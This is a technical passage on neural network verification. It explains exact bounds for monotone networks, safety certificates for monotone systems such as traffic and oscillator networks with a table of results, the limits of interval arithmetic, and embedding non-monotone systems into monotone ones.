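A monotone network reaches its minimum and maximum output at corners of the box, so two ordinary runs give its exact range, however many inputs it has. One run sets every input to its lower limit, and the other sets every input to its upper limit. If the output falls when a particular input rises, we swap that input's two limits. A network with non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease is monotone.

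The running example isn't monotone, since f = |x₂| when x₁ = 0. For x₂ between −1 and 1, f equals 1 at both endpoints, so checking only the endpoints misses the minimum of 0 at x₂ = 0.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use monotone networks to prove that a system never reaches an unsafe state. The system must also be monotone, meaning that a higher state now never leads to a lower state later. Traffic is an example, because more cars on one stretch of road don't reduce the number further along. Their method is for systems whose equations are unknown but which have a simulator that can be queried for the next state F(x).

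As with the barrier functions for controllers, the proof must show that if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0. Take a box with lower corner p and upper corner q. If B(p) is positive, B is positive throughout the box, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise it is enough to check that B(F(q)) ≤ 0, because for every x in the box

B(F(x)) ≤ B(F(q)) ≤ 0.

Their method can also look several steps ahead, which reduces the number of boxes needed. The table lists some of the systems it certified.

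| System | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Protein production in a cell | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 h |

The number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of state variables, but the theorem that shows this assumes that the initial number of boxes does not grow. Monotonicity makes each box quick to check, but it does not guarantee that a few boxes are enough. In a traffic example with only two state variables and a one-step check, the proof needed 103,000 boxes. The proofs also require the system to be monotone, which Alavi and colleagues assume from knowledge of its structure.

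### What these networks can represent

The main objection to training or designing networks for tight bounds is that such a network may be unable to represent the function it should learn. This has been proven for exact interval bounds. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that no ReLU network can classify certain sets of three points on a line so that interval arithmetic proves everything that should hold around them. Even for a function as simple as |x|, no ReLU network has interval bounds that are exact on every interval.

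Almost exact bounds are possible, however. Baader and colleagues proved that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any margin ε, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it. Later work shows that constructing one can be computationally hard.

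Baader and colleagues report that training image classifiers with interval bounds severely reduces their accuracy. Tighter relaxations allow a wider range of functions, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that most certified training still uses interval bounds because they are easier to optimise. The grid and surrogate networks lost much less accuracy under mild penalties. These results may not carry over to harder tasks, because the networks predict numbers instead of labels and many of the surrogates had more neurons than their simple target functions required.

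A monotone network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can compute only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It can't represent min(x, 1), for example, which rises and then levels off. Alavi and colleagues avoid this restriction by taking the minimum of several monotone networks, each of which receives the maximum of several weighted sums. They prove that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes as closely as required. In two tests with a 12-hour limit, it produced a certificate, while a network with non-negative weights and an older monotone design did not.

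They also prove that monotone certificates are sufficient for their problem. If the system is monotone and every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, then the system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists. When the system is safe, one such certificate B is low on all reachable states and every state below them, and high elsewhere. This B is monotone, and the set where it is low contains no unsafe state.

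For systems that aren't monotone, Alavi and colleagues point to a standard construction that embeds any system in a larger monotone one by separating the influences that raise a quantity from those that lower it. The bounds stay sound but may no longer be exact. In the running example, we can replace x₂ in the second neuron with a separate variable y₂:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − y₂).

This function never decreases in x₁ or x₂ and never increases in y₂, so it reaches its maximum at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y₂ = −1. That maximum is 4, the same bound as interval arithmetic gives, because the construction lets x₂ and y₂ differ.
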